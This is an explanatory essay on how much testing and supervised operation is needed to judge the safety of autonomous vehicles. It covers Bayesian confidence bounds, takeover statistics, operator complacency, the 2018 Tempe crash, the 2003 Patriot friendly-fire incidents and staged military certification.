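An army can judge an autonomous supply truck mainly against soldiers driving the same route, rather than against the American road average, which includes motorcycles but not ambushes. If driving that route is very dangerous, the army can accept a much higher accident rate and needs far fewer test miles to check it. This reasoning applies to harm to the soldiers the truck replaces, but it's a poor argument for accepting more harm to civilians who live along the road.

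Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers can't establish the safety of driverless cars by test-driving alone. They called for simulation, scenario tests, pilot projects and regulations that officials would revise as evidence came in. RAND's *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (2016) adds that it may therefore be impossible to measure the cars' safety accurately until very many are on the road.

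*Autonomous Vehicle Safety* (Jones, 2025) quotes a mailing-list exchange in which Lorenzo Strigini, who studies software reliability in London, defended the 275 million figure. He thought the conclusion was right if the only evidence of safety is how far the vehicle has driven without an accident. Much of his research is about what an assessor can claim when other evidence is also available.

### Why the next step should be small

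An official who has to approve next month's driving can ask for the chance that next month goes well, which is a more modest request than a lifetime accident rate. Bayesian statistics can calculate that chance directly, but it requires a "prior", the probabilities assigned before the test to the possible failure rates.

The simplest prior is uniform, meaning that every value of $p$ between 0 and 1 is equally likely. After $n$ clean miles, the chance that the next $m$ are also clean is

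$$\frac{\int_0^1 (1-p)^{n+m}\,dp}{\int_0^1 (1-p)^{n}\,dp} = \frac{n+1}{n+m+1}.$$

For a truck with 2,000 clean miles, this gives:

| Further miles | Chance that all are clean |
|---|---|
| 105 | 95% |
| 200 | 91% |
| 2,000 | 50% |
| 20,000 | 9% |

How much testing justifies a step up depends on the size of the step relative to the system's experience. An extra 200 miles is a small step for a truck that has driven 2,000 miles but a big one for a truck that has driven 100.

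Dividing a big step into small ones lets the army stop after the first failure, but it doesn't make a failure over the whole distance any less likely. Ten steps of 200 miles have the same 50% chance of being completed without a failure as one step of 2,000 miles. If the army instead sends out a whole fleet to drive the 2,000 miles at once, and looks at the results only afterwards, it should expect one failure on average. Half the time there would be none, and the rest of the time about two.

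All these percentages depend on the prior. The uniform prior gives a 90% chance that the truck fails more often than once every ten miles, and nobody would send out a truck they believed that about. Another standard choice, the Jeffreys prior, gives more weight to very low and very high failure rates, and it raises the chance of another 2,000 clean miles from 50% to 71% for the same record. The effect of a bad prior fades slowly when the record contains no failures.

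### Starting from a belief someone can defend

A group of researchers that includes Strigini, Andrey Povyakalo, Peter Bishop and Xingyu Zhao avoids this problem with a method they call conservative Bayesian inference. The assessor states only what they can justify, for example that they are 80% confident the failure rate is below one in 1,000, rather than specifying a complete prior. Many priors fit that statement, and the researchers find the one that leads to the most pessimistic conclusion. *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* (Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2011) presents an early version.

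In *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020) applied the method to the RAND problem. They imagined a company that is trying to build cars 100 times safer than human drivers and is 90% confident, before road testing, that it has succeeded. To become 95% confident that the cars are at least as safe as humans, the company needs 69 million miles without a death, a quarter of RAND's figure. If it starts 10% confident, it needs 476 million.

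The reason is clearer when confidence is expressed as odds, where 95% is 19 to 1. A company that starts at 9 to 1 has to roughly double its odds, while one that starts at 1 to 9 has to multiply them by 171. A given number of clean miles multiplies the odds by the same factor for both companies.

The distances are much shorter where the requirement is modest, as it may be for industrial or farm vehicles in restricted areas. For example, the goal might be one failure in 10,000 miles, while the test only has to show that the vehicle does better than one in 1,000. If testers are already 90% confident that the vehicle meets the goal, they need fewer than 1,000 miles without a failure, compared with about 3,000 under the usual calculation. A pallet carrier in a guarded depot could plausibly drive either distance within a few months.

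The method requires more evidence once failures occur. In RAND's analysis, a record with 43 deaths supports a claim of being 20% better than human drivers after about 5 billion miles. The conservative analysis would require 79 billion miles. Zhao and colleagues also warn that the most pessimistic prior depends on the question. An assessor who reuses the prior from one calculation in another can get an answer that is too optimistic while believing it is cautious.

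### Bootstrapping confidence

Developers often deploy a new self-driving vehicle on a small scale and expand if nothing goes wrong, according to *Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections and their Effect on Safety* (2025). In *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation*, Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022) worked out how much expansion a mishap-free record can support. The assessor supplies one number, the probability before operation that the system has no design fault that could cause a mishap. The method assumes that mishaps on different trips are independent and equally likely, that the vehicle and its use stay the same, and that past trips are a fair sample of future ones.

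The paper's main result is a "confidence horizon", the amount of future operation over which the chance of no mishap stays above a chosen level. It grows in proportion to past operation. The horizons below are converted from the paper's ratios for a truck that has driven 2,000 miles without a mishap, with a required confidence of 95%.

| Prior confidence that the truck is faultless | Confidence horizon |
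|---|---|
| 92% | 10,000 miles |
| 82% | 2,000 miles |
| 72% | 1,000 miles |
| 50% | 400 miles |
| 7% | 80 miles |

In the 82% example, there is an 18% chance that the truck has a fault, and in the worst case the fault causes a failure about once in 2,700 miles. This is the worst case because a truck with a much worse fault would probably have failed already, and one with a much milder fault would probably survive the next 2,000 miles. A truck with the worst-case fault had a 48% chance of its clean record, while a faultless truck was certain to have one. The clean record therefore raises the probability that the truck is faultless from 82% to about 91%. If the truck is in the remaining 9% of cases, it again has a 48% chance of surviving the next 2,000 miles, so its overall chance of surviving them is 95%.

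The same 2,000 miles give a 50%, 71% or 95% chance of 2,000 more, depending on what the assessor believed at the start. An official who sees only the final percentage can't tell whether it came mostly from driving or from confidence in the engineers.

Bishop and colleagues also show how quickly a growing fleet uses up its horizon. In one example, five vehicles have run for two years without a mishap, and the assessor was 92% confident at the start that they were faultless. Those 120 vehicle-months of experience support another 600, which would last five vehicles ten years. But if a factory starts adding ten vehicles a month, the fleet uses up the 600 in about ten months. If the factory adds only three a month in the first year, the horizon doesn't fall below about 15 months. The army should therefore judge a step by total fleet mileage, even when each truck does the same work as the prototypes.

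The authors think a high probability of no faults is plausible for simple safety functions in places such as mines and factories, but they don't expect it for cars in ordinary traffic. Trucks near a front line are like mine vehicles in number but like cars in the variety of situations they meet, so the method suits them badly. For a complex system, the assessor can instead claim that the failure rate is below some small limit, but the prediction then never becomes better than that limit. If the limit is one failure in 1,000 trips, even a million trips without a failure won't bring the predicted rate below it.

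The prior is the weakest part of the argument. Bishop and his co-authors mention expensively developed software that proved very unreliable, including early Space Shuttle software that had a 1 in 67 chance per flight of failing to start properly. *How to reason about Risk, given Inevitable Doubt* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2024) gives the Boeing 737 MAX and Fukushima as examples of badly wrong assessments.

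The prior could be based on the record of earlier systems that passed the same checks. If 36 comparable systems had passed and all had proved faultless, the army could claim with 95% confidence that at least 92% of systems that pass are faultless. The army is unlikely to have that many comparable systems, so a supplier's assurance that its software is 92% likely to be faultless contains a good deal of opinion, and the supplier has an interest in giving a high figure.

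### What growth curves are good for

Early in development a truck fails often and engineers keep fixing it, so a model with a constant failure rate is wrong. Reliability engineers use growth curves instead. The Crow-AMSAA model takes its name from Larry Crow and the Army Materiel Systems Analysis Activity, a forerunner of the DEVCOM Analysis Center, where he developed it in the 1970s. It assumes that the expected number of failures after $t$ miles is

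$$N(t) = \lambda t^{\beta}.$$

Failures accumulate at a steady rate if $\beta$ is 1 and become rarer if it is below 1. The current failure rate is the slope of the curve, $\lambda \beta t^{\beta - 1}$, which equals $\beta N(t)/t$.

Suppose a truck has failed 20 times by 1,000 miles and 40 times by 4,000. The failures doubled while the distance quadrupled, so $\beta$ is 0.5. The truck averaged one failure per 100 miles over the whole test, but its current rate is one per 200 miles. If the trend continues, the rate will fall to one per 400 miles after 16,000 miles of driving, one per 670 after about 45,000, and one per 10,000 only after 10 million. On that trend, more of the same work won't produce a very safe truck in any reasonable time, so the programme needs a different design or easier conditions.

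Section 5.6.4 of the Department of Defense guidebook recommends such curves for autonomous systems. Testers would plot major and minor failures, losses of control and incorrect decisions, then estimate when the system will be good enough. The guidebook sensibly warns that testers may choose a model that doesn't suit the data, estimate its parameters badly or ignore its assumptions, and that most models don't account for changes in the environment. If the testers move the truck from broken tracks to good roads at 4,000 miles, failures will become rarer and the curve will look like engineering progress.

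A projected rate also describes a version of the truck that doesn't exist yet. Many companies record how often safety drivers take over, and Zhao and colleagues consider extrapolating from these takeovers useful for planning but unsuitable for safety claims. Future fixes may be harder than past ones, and Bishop and his co-authors point out that repairs to a machine-learning system might make its failure rate rise and fall without lasting improvement.

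Growth curves and zero-failure tests can still work together. The army can use the curve to judge when the truck is probably ready, then freeze the software and run a separate test on that version. If the engineers fix a known fault during the second test, they have to start counting again. This takes time, and at Fort Polk the software already looked out of date before the Army had finished its trial.

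### When the truck or the road changes

Most self-driving vehicles get new software while their developers are still testing them. If developers discarded the whole test record at every update, they could never build a long one, but an update can also introduce a dangerous fault.

Zhao and colleagues calculated how many more test miles a company needs if it is slightly unsure about a change. In their example, a vehicle has driven 69 million miles without a death, enough for the 95% claim. If the company is certain that the new version is no worse, it needs no further miles. If it is 99% certain, it needs another 19 million. At 80%, it needs 170 million, far more than the original test. This last result is counterintuitive, but it arises because the company began with strong evidence that the old version met its design goal, and has only a weaker belief that the new version is probably no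 worse than the old one.

The same calculation applies when the vehicle moves to a new city. A very long clean record in the first city can even make the second harder to approve, because the record may show that the first city was unusually easy rather than that the vehicle is good everywhere.

*The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes later methods for counting evidence gathered before a change. Some of these methods assume that the change is an improvement.

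Old evidence can add little confidence even when the new conditions are easier. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026) gives the example of a vehicle that moves from conditions where 14% of situations are adverse to conditions where 9% are. The assessor wants to claim a failure rate below one in 1,000 situations. With 200 failure-free situations in the new conditions and none from the old, confidence in the claim is 84%. Adding 1,000 failure-free situations from the old conditions raises it to about 90%, and further old evidence adds almost nothing.

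Staged autonomy usually moves a system into harder conditions, as when the army approves a truck for night driving or for a road with civilian traffic. The truck's daytime record still shows that its brakes work and that it can follow a lane, but includes almost no miles that test whatever makes night driving difficult. This is a good reason to change one thing at a time. Another is that if the army changes the software, the route and the supervision together and the truck then fails, it will have trouble working out why.

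### Fleets that fail together, and enemies that learn

The formulas treat each mile as a separate trial. Suppose five trucks follow one another for 400 miles without a failure, covering 2,000 truck-miles on the same road, in the same weather and light. If anything that stopped one truck would have stopped them all, the record counts as only 400 miles of testing, and it rules out failure rates worse than one in 133 miles instead of one in 670. The record is probably worth somewhere between 400 and 2,000 miles, because dust affects the fifth truck more than the first. Testers would learn more by running the five trucks on different roads.

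Shared software also changes the consequences of a failure. If each of 100 trucks has a 1% chance of breaking down on a given day, and the breakdowns are independent, the army loses about one truck a day and hardly notices. If the breakdowns all come from one software fault, the whole fleet stops on one day in 100, on average. The average number of breakdowns is the same, but only the shared fault can leave a brigade without fuel. An army can limit this risk by giving an update to a few trucks first, or by keeping some trucks on the older version.

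The model does not work against an enemy who looks for weaknesses, because there is no longer a fixed probability to estimate. In *Trustworthy Autonomy*, a 2020 study for the Institute for Defense Analyses, Porter, Bieber and colleagues recommend measuring how quickly adversaries can find ways to exploit a system and how quickly its owners can counter them.

The faster an army fixes weaknesses in its trucks, the less time they are vulnerable. In a simple model, the enemy needs 30 days to find a trick that stops the trucks, the army needs 90 days to fix it, and then the enemy starts looking for another. The trucks are vulnerable 75% of the time, or 25% if the army needs only ten days. But every fix changes the software, so the army that responds fastest also has the least driving experience with its current version. It can reduce this problem by keeping most fixes small and rerunning a large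 set of old tests after each one. Exercises in which soldiers try to defeat the trucks would provide some of the missing evidence, though a real enemy will try different tricks.

### What simulation and scenario tests add

Ordinary driving is an inefficient way to study rare events, because most miles are uneventful. Testers can instead estimate how often each kind of situation occurs and how often the truck fails in it. If situation $i$ occurs $f_i$ times per mile and the truck fails in a fraction $q_i$ of cases, the overall failure rate is

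$$p = \sum_i f_i q_i.$$

Suppose a truck meets a person lying in the road once every 10,000 miles. On a test track, engineers place a dummy in its path 300 times, in different positions and light, and the truck stops every time. By the 3/T rule, the truck fails to stop in at most 1% of such encounters, or at most once per million miles. Collecting 300 encounters on the road would take 3 million miles of driving. *CUBICS* (2026) develops this approach for machine-learning components, with a separate failure probability for each kind of situation.

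The calculation depends on an accurate list of situations and their frequencies. The Saudi highways had speed bumps, and a test plan without speed bumps would have missed the problem no matter how many dummies the truck avoided. A war can also change the frequencies suddenly. Road driving is therefore still necessary, partly to discover what belongs on the list. If trucks on a new route keep meeting unlisted situations, it is too early to use this kind of calculation for that route.

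Simulation lets engineers run many more cases, including ones too dangerous to stage. By 2020 Waymo had driven more than 20 million miles on roads and more than 10 billion in simulation, according to Zhao and colleagues. Engineers can't simply add the simulated miles to the real ones in the 3/T formula, because a simulator may be wrong about, for example, how a laser pulse reflects from wet mud, and running it a million times won't correct the error.

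In conservative Bayesian inference, simulation can support the prior. Raising the company's initial confidence from 10% to 90% cut the required test from 476 million miles to 69 million, so convincing simulation can replace a great deal of driving. An inaccurate simulator is therefore dangerous, because the company could skip the road tests that would have revealed the simulator's errors.

Engineers validate a simulator by comparing its results with real tests that they didn't use to build it. They should record the simulated result before running the real truck, and include cases near the truck's limits. They should also check that failures on the road reappear in simulation. If they check 29 real failures and all of them reappear, they can claim with 95% confidence that the simulator reproduces at least 90% of failures like those. The claim doesn't extend to kinds of failure that have never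 occurred on the road, and a simulator accurate for dry gravel needs new checks for snow.

Some military systems allow few such comparisons. Porter and colleagues describe systems that are too dangerous to test live and too difficult to simulate credibly. They compare these systems to newly qualified doctors, and recommend that the military first field the least risky capability, under supervision, while the system records what it would have done with the riskier capabilities.

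## What supervised operation shows about unsupervised operation

Suppose an automated truck drives 10,000 miles with a soldier in the cab as safety operator and has one accident. That record is of the truck and the soldier working together. Before the army takes the soldier out, it needs to know how the truck would have done alone.

The answer depends on how many dangerous situations the soldier caught. Call a situation dangerous if it ends in a collision unless somebody intervenes. If the software gets into $h$ dangerous situations per 10,000 miles and the operator misses a fraction $m$ of them, the accident rates are

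$$\text{supervised} = hm, \qquad \text{unsupervised} = h.$$

An operator who catches 90% of the problems makes the truck look ten times safer than it is. The zero-failure bounds weaken by the same factor. A record of 2,000 clean miles rules out supervised accident rates worse than one per 670 miles, but with that operator in the cab, the truck's own rate could still be as high as one per 67 miles. The army has to estimate $h$ or $m$ separately, and the log of takeovers is the obvious source.

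### Why takeover counts mislead

Takeovers are far more common than accidents, so a trend in them becomes visible much sooner. California requires companies that test automated cars to report takeovers. *Impact of Level 2/3 Automated Driving Technology on Road Work Zone Safety* (2025) counts more than 160,000 takeover records since 2014 and just over 100 accident reports, or roughly 1,600 takeovers per accident.

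Zhao and colleagues nevertheless consider it wrong, and potentially dangerous, to treat the takeover rate as a measure of safety. Takeovers include both cases where the vehicle detects a fault and hands over control and cases where the driver steps in because of a problem the vehicle hasn't detected. A nervous driver may also step in when the vehicle would have coped, or because the ride is uncomfortable, while a relaxed driver may miss a real danger that passes by luck and goes unlogged. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) adds that the rate can fall as drivers come to trust a vehicle, even if the system hasn't changed. If a nervous soldier takes over 40 times in 10,000 miles and a calm one takes over 10 times, replacing the first with the second lowers the takeover rate by 75% with no change to the truck.

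The count also depends on what people choose to log. Waymo counts every time automated driving ends, while California's rules cover only certain safety-related takeovers. According to *Automated Vehicle Crash Sequences* (2021), before 2018 some companies didn't clearly separate takeovers started by the car from those started by the driver, or from those engineers provoked by planting faults.

A target for the number of takeovers makes the count less reliable, because a crew can meet the target by intervening less. Some takeovers also remove the most useful evidence. If the soldier drives by hand through every village, the log contains one takeover per village, but the truck is never tested driving itself through one.

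### Replaying takeovers in simulation

Engineers can learn more by estimating what would have happened without each takeover. Suppose the soldier took over 20 times during the truck's 10,000 miles, in addition to the accident. For each takeover, the engineers load the recording up to the moment the soldier intervened, then simulate the next few seconds with the software still driving. If six of the 20 simulations end in a collision, the truck would have had about seven accidents without the soldier, rather than one. The engineers should simulate the accident the same way, since the soldier may have caused it by grabbing the wheel. If so, the estimate is six.

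Waymo used replay to estimate what would have happened without operator takeovers during a year of driving around Phoenix, Arizona. *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (Schwall, Daniel and colleagues, 2020) describes 6.1 million miles with trained operators and 65,000 with nobody at the wheel. The cars had 20 actual contacts with vehicles or people, some of them trivial, and replay showed another 27 that takeovers had prevented. None of the 47 was likely to cause severe injuries. Fewer than 0.1% of takeovers had prevented a contact, which implies that there were at least 27,000 takeovers.

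Judging by the ratio of 47 to 20, the operators prevented a little over half of the contacts. The breakdown below is more useful. Schwall and colleagues list two of the real contacts as simulated because they would have been worse without the operator, so the totals are 18 real and 29 simulated.

| Kind of contact | Real | Simulated |
|---|---|---|
| Rear-end collision | 14 | 2 |
| Collision with a turning or crossing vehicle | 1 | 14 |
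| Sideswipe | 1 | 9 |
| Other | 2 | 4 |

In all 14 real rear-end collisions, another vehicle ran into the back of Waymo's car, and an operator can do little about that. But the operators prevented or softened almost every collision with a turning or crossing vehicle, and most of the sideswipes, in which another vehicle had usually changed lanes into Waymo's car. Removing the operators would have added few rear-end collisions but many of the other two kinds. An army whose trucks showed a similar pattern of collisions could start by taking the soldier out of the cab on routes where no other traffic can cross the truck's path or change lanes beside it, such as a single-lane road closed to civilians.

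The hardest part of replay is predicting how other people would have behaved. Schwall and colleagues describe a car that slows for a pedestrian on the pavement. The operator sees that the pedestrian isn't going to cross, takes over and speeds up again, so the driver behind never has to brake. If engineers replay the scene with the software slowing down and the car behind following its recorded path, the two cars overlap, although a real driver would probably have braked. Whenever Waymo finds an overlap, it replaces the recorded path with a model of how people brake and swerve. *Efficient Safety Testing of Autonomous Vehicles via Adaptive Search over Crash-Derived Scenarios* (2025), by contrast, describes simulations that keep the other vehicle on a fixed path.

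That model gives one response to each situation, though real drivers vary. The invented estimate should therefore use probabilities. If $a$ accidents would have happened anyway and takeover $i$ had a probability $p_i$ of averting another, the expected number without a supervisor is

$$a + \sum_i p_i.$$

If six takeovers certainly averted a collision and each of the other 14 had a 10% chance of doing so, the estimate rises from 7 to 8.4 accidents. Chance adds more uncertainty, so even with a perfect simulator, seven accidents in 10,000 miles rule out only accident rates worse than about one in 760 miles.

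Waymo could check its estimate against its 65,000 driverless miles. At a rate of 47 contacts in 6.1 million miles, it should have expected about half a contact, and it had one. That result is consistent with the estimate, but none or two would have been as well. *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (2020) states that neither simulation nor driving is enough on its own to decide whether a vehicle is ready.

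An army that copied the method would have to keep full sensor recordings and replay each takeover with the software that was running at the time. Waymo did this because it had used lessons from those takeovers to improve its newer software. If a contractor replays last year's takeovers with this year's software and finds no collisions, that mostly shows that the engineers fixed the problems they knew about.

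Waymo also calibrated its model of other drivers with data on real collisions and near misses. Armies have much less data on how civilians react to a driverless convoy, and an enemy's behavior is hard to predict.

The army also has to count failures other than collisions, such as strandings. On the Saudi highways, automated trucks stopped for speed bumps until the person on board took over. Replay would show no collision in these cases, but without that person the truck would have stayed stopped in the road. If eight of the 14 harmless takeovers in the invented example ended that way, the unsupervised truck would have seven accidents and eight strandings per 10,000 miles.

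### Software that decides but does not act

In shadow mode, a person drives while the software receives the same sensor data and records what it would have done. According to *An Overview about Emerging Technologies of Autonomous Driving* (2023), Tesla was the first company to explicitly propose shadow mode for mass-produced cars, as a way to select useful data. Engineers look for moments when the software and the driver disagree. *Towards Knowledge-driven Autonomous Driving* (2023) describes how developers can also use the driver's decisions to train the software.

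Shadow mode is cheap and nearly harmless, and an army could run it on every supply truck it already drives by hand. Its weakness is that the software's decisions don't affect what happens next. If the software were driving at 40 km/h and steered one degree too far to the left without correcting itself, the truck would drift about 2 metres in ten seconds, enough to put it in the ditch on a narrow track. In shadow mode, the soldier keeps the truck in the middle, so the software makes each decision from a good position. The log contains a long series of one-degree disagreements, none of which looks serious.

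When a soldier is driving, the record also doesn't show how other people would have reacted to the software's choices. If the software would have braked at a crossing where the soldier drove on, nobody learns whether the pedestrian would have stepped out or the truck behind would have stopped. Replay covers a few seconds of such consequences, but the rest can be observed only when the software drives.

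When the software disagrees with the soldier, the soldier may be the one who is wrong. Both may also overlook the same mine, so agreement doesn't prove that the software is safe. Shadow mode works best for decisions that can be judged separately from one another. During an exercise, a missile battery could classify every friendly aircraft that flies past without firing, and its owners could count how many it would have fired at, because the aircraft follow the same paths however the battery classifies them.

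### How well people watch machines

All these methods rely on the supervisor for safety, but supervising can erode the supervisor's skill and attention. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described the problem in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), an essay about people who run automated plants and aircraft. Designers automate what they can and leave the rest to the operator, who then gets less practice but has to take over when something unusual happens. Bainbridge cited research in which even motivated people couldn't keep an effective watch for more than about half an hour when very little was happening. She concluded that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need a person to step in, may require the most spending on operator training.

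Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh tested part of this in *Performance Consequences of Automation-Induced "Complacency"* (1993). Volunteers at a flight simulator steered, managed fuel and watched an automatic engine monitor that sometimes failed. The monitor's reliability stayed constant for some volunteers and alternated between high and low for others. After about 20 minutes, the constant-reliability group was much worse at noticing failures, and over the whole experiment it caught about a third of them, compared with about four fifths for the other group. When watching the monitor was their only task, people noticed failures very well in both conditions. A soldier who also has to navigate and listen to the radio may therefore be a poor supervisor of a truck that behaves consistently.

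Reaction times vary even more. In the California reports, test drivers took control an average of 0.83 to 0.87 seconds after an alert, according to *Automated Vehicle Crash Sequences*. In a simulator experiment by Eriksson and Stanton, *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles* (2017), 26 ordinary drivers took about 2 to 26 seconds to respond to a request that wasn't urgent. A truck at 40 km/h covers about 9 metres in the test drivers' average time and up to 290 metres in the time the simulator drivers took. The test drivers were paid to watch the road, and both measurements start with an alert, which the software can't give if it hasn't detected the danger.

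Zhao and colleagues therefore expect that as driving software improves, its supervisors will become less able to intervene when needed, because they lose track of the situation or trust the vehicle too much. In the formula, $h$ falls and $m$ rises.

### Tempe, 2018

At 9:58 p.m. on 18 March 2018, an Uber test car in automated mode hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was walking her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The road was dry and had street lighting. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reported in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) that the operator had been in charge of the car for about 19 minutes. A long shift therefore doesn't explain the crash.

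According to Smart Cities Dive, the car detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact but kept changing its classification of her, never identified her as a pedestrian and didn't predict that she would cross the road. It recognised an emergency only 1.2 seconds before hitting her. A car at 40 mph covers about 100 metres in 5.6 seconds, which is ample room to stop, but only 21 metres in 1.2 seconds, which generally isn't enough. Uber also hadn't designed the system to brake for an imminent collision, as KPBS (2019) reported. It relied on the operator to brake, but she was watching a video on a mobile device.

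The investigators gave the operator's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause of the crash. They also criticised Uber's risk assessment, its oversight of operators and its lack of measures against complacency. Less than five months earlier, Uber had cut the number of people in each test car from two to one, according to Fortune (2019), and its self-driving unit had no formal safety plan. In terms of staged autonomy, Uber had taken a step by reducing supervision.

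The car lacked protections that it would have had with either less autonomy or more. The Volvo's factory-fitted emergency braking was on when a person drove but off under computer control. Uber later told investigators that its new software would have identified Herzberg and started braking more than four seconds before the impact. That is the company's own claim, but any car without an operator would have needed some ability of this kind, and Uber could leave it out only because it was relying on the operator.

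### The Patriot in 2003

The Patriot is an American air defence system that shoots down missiles and aircraft. During the invasion of Iraq in March and April 2003, Patriot batteries shot down a British and an American fighter in separate incidents, killing three people, according to Fox News. A battery also wrongly tracked a third aircraft, and the pilot bombed the battery's radar.

The Defense Science Board's (2005) review of the Patriot's performance echoes Bainbridge's warning. According to MIT Technology Review, the Board called the system a "substantial success" against missiles but described its operating protocol as "largely automatic". The magazine reported that the 40 American batteries were set for a high degree of automation. The Board thought the operators should have had a larger role in choosing targets, SpaceNews reported. It also blamed poor friend-or-foe identification equipment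 and the lack of a way to combine the Patriot's radar picture with data from other sensors. Arms Control Wonk's *Patriot Performance in Iraq* quotes the Board as writing that the problem was "not exactly a surprise" and that it was puzzled why nobody had fixed it.

Giving the operators a larger role might not have been enough, because they were out of practice. According to an Army briefing quoted in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), the Army had trained Patriot officers for 12 years mainly to deal with ballistic missiles, and some of the skills they needed to track everything else in the air had deteriorated. Operators could still override the system, but without those skills they were poorly prepared to judge when they should.

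Friendly aircraft made up 18% of the Patriot's engagements, which is consistent with two friendly aircraft and nine enemy missiles. The U.S. Army Research Laboratory called that rate unacceptable. Many coalition aircraft were flying, so a very small chance of error per aircraft could have produced both losses. If friendly aircraft came within range of a battery 100,000 times in a war, and the battery wrongly fired on one in 50,000 of those passes, the army should expect two losses. A training exercise with 1,000 such passes would still have a 98% chance of ending without a mistaken firing.

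### When the middle step is the worst one

In the invented example, the truck got into seven dangerous situations in 10,000 miles and the soldier missed one. Suppose engineers improve the software so that the truck gets into only four, but the soldier relaxes and misses two. The number of accidents would double despite the better software.

| Software | Operator on board | Dangerous situations per 10,000 miles | Missed by the operator | Accidents |
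|---|---|---|---|---|
| First version | Yes | 7 | 1 | 1 |
| Second version | Yes | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| Third version | No | 1 | – | 1 |

Removing the soldier from the second version would raise the number of accidents to four. An official who relied on takeovers might still decide to do it, because the takeovers that prevented a collision have fallen from six to two. The army would do better to skip the second version and go from closely supervised trucks to trucks that need no supervisor.

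These numbers are made up to show that the middle can be the worst, though it isn't always. Waymo drove 6.1 million miles in the middle, with operators whose only job was to watch the road, and had no serious injuries. *Impact of Level 2/3 Automated Driving Technology on Road Work Zone Safety* reports that many accidents with automated vehicles, particularly those with casualties, are connected with takeovers, but that doesn't establish that more or less automation would have made the same roads safer. RAND's minimally manned convoy, with one soldier alone in each follower truck, is also in the middle, and its safety depends largely on how long that soldier can stay alert.

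An army can measure how often its soldiers miss faults by having engineers plant harmless ones throughout long shifts. If the engineers plant 30 and the soldiers catch every one, the army can be 95% confident that the soldiers miss no more than about 10% of faults like those. The planted faults may also keep the soldiers alert, much as the unreliable engine monitor did for the volunteers. In that case, the result applies only while the planting continues.

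If the soldiers do badly, the army could put a second person in each cab, shorten the shifts or skip the step. Skipping the step would lose the experience the army would have gained from it. The army can recover some of that experience by running the new software in shadow mode on trucks that soldiers drive, and by sending empty trucks around closed roads with no people on them.

### One crew, several machines

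Armies also want each soldier to supervise more machines. A record from one soldier watching one truck doesn't show how well this would work, because several trucks may need help at once. Suppose one soldier watches five trucks, and each independently needs help 5% of the time. When one truck needs help, there is a chance of $1 - 0.95^4$, or about 19%, that at least one of the others does too.

According to Military Times, the Army Research Laboratory reported in September 2026 on a two-week simulation of a larger formation. Thirteen soldiers ran a crewed control vehicle, two robotic combat vehicles, a next-generation aircraft and a shared set of small drones against a human-controlled opposing force. The soldiers adapted quickly and worked out effective ways to coordinate, and their reported workload stayed stable as the missions became more complex.

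The stable workload is encouraging for anyone who feared that the machines would overwhelm their crew, but it doesn't show that people notice failures. Someone who has stopped paying attention may well report a light workload. The 13 soldiers also worked as one formation, so their results are closer to a single trial than to 13. Two weeks is too short for skills to fade as they did among Patriot officers.

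People may also behave differently when the vehicles are real. *Examining the Difference in Human Behavior Between Virtual and Real-World Human-Robot Teaming* (2026) notes that earlier research on one person and one robot often found that people perceive virtual and real robots differently. Its experiment compares the trust, workload, strategy and situational awareness of people who do a security task with robots in a virtual setting with those of people who do the same kind of task in the real world.

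In 2024, after tests in California, Army leaders thought that five soldiers in one control vehicle could run two robotic combat vehicles, with one soldier driving the control vehicle and two operating each robot. Later testing found that the job would probably take more soldiers, according to Breaking Defense (2024). Those early robots had little autonomy, and better software might reduce the number. To find out, the Army would have to run the formation with real vehicles, make some of them fail without warning, and record how long the crew takes to notice.

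## How each step is approved, limited and reversed

Even if tests show that an automated truck no longer needs a soldier in the cab, an official still has to write a permission that covers what the truck may do, where, for how long and under whose supervision. It should also cover what would make the army put the soldier back.

### Choosing which tests to run

No single method gives enough evidence for such a decision, according to the Department of Defense's 2025 guidebook. Simulation can run through trillions of situations, but only by simplifying them. Exercises with real troops are accurate but so expensive that testers can afford only a few. The guidebook recommends alternating between large, simplified tests and small, realistic ones.

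Testers start with one component, such as the truck's obstacle detector and its camera, and run it through a large batch of simulated cases. Many of these cases are so easy or so hopeless that the testers would learn nothing by repeating them on a real track. If the simulated detector always sees a person 40 metres away, never sees one at 120 metres, and is unreliable between 60 and 80 metres, the testers should spend their track time on the 60 to 80 metre range. If the real detector already misses people at 40 metres, the simulator is wrong, so engineers correct it and rerun the batch. If the results agree, the testers add components or harder conditions and repeat, until they are testing whole trucks alongside soldiers and other vehicles. The last tests should combine threats, because a truck that copes with dust alone and jamming alone may not cope with both at once.

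Testing a truck on cases that testers chose for their difficulty is an efficient way to find its limits, but it can mislead an official who wants a failure rate. If the truck misses a dummy in 10 of 50 such cases, that doesn't mean it misses 20% of the people it encounters.

The guidebook acknowledges a conflict between the speed and quality of testing, which gets worse when new software arrives weekly or even daily. It supports testing after fielding partly because many of the most serious failures are too rare to show up earlier. Any approval before this testing is provisional, and the testers would monitor the trucks in service and send "red teams" to try to make them fail.

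### Certifying one task at a time

The Department of Defense guidebook describes task-based certification, in which officials certify a system for particular tasks in its intended environment instead of passing or failing it against a full list of requirements. They add tasks as the system improves, much as soldiers earn certificates one by one during training. Testers divide a task such as delivering water into subtasks and measure each for accuracy, time and safety. Officials might certify a truck to drive the route but not to reverse up to the unloading point, where a soldier would take the controls.

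The guidebook would base some pass marks on existing military standards for people, but it warns that suitable standards may not exist or may not apply to a machine. Tests for people also leave out tasks that people find easy. For example, armies don't test whether recruits can tell a pile of leaves from a tree trunk, but the DEVCOM analysts feared that a vehicle might not be able to.

*A Framework for Evidence-Based Licensure of Adaptive Autonomous Systems* (Tate, Grier and colleagues, 2016), written for the Institute for Defense Analyses, similarly proposes licensing an autonomous system, with restrictions, based on evidence about how it makes decisions as well as what it does. The institute considers comprehensive testing impractical or impossible for systems that learn, because their response to the same input can change.

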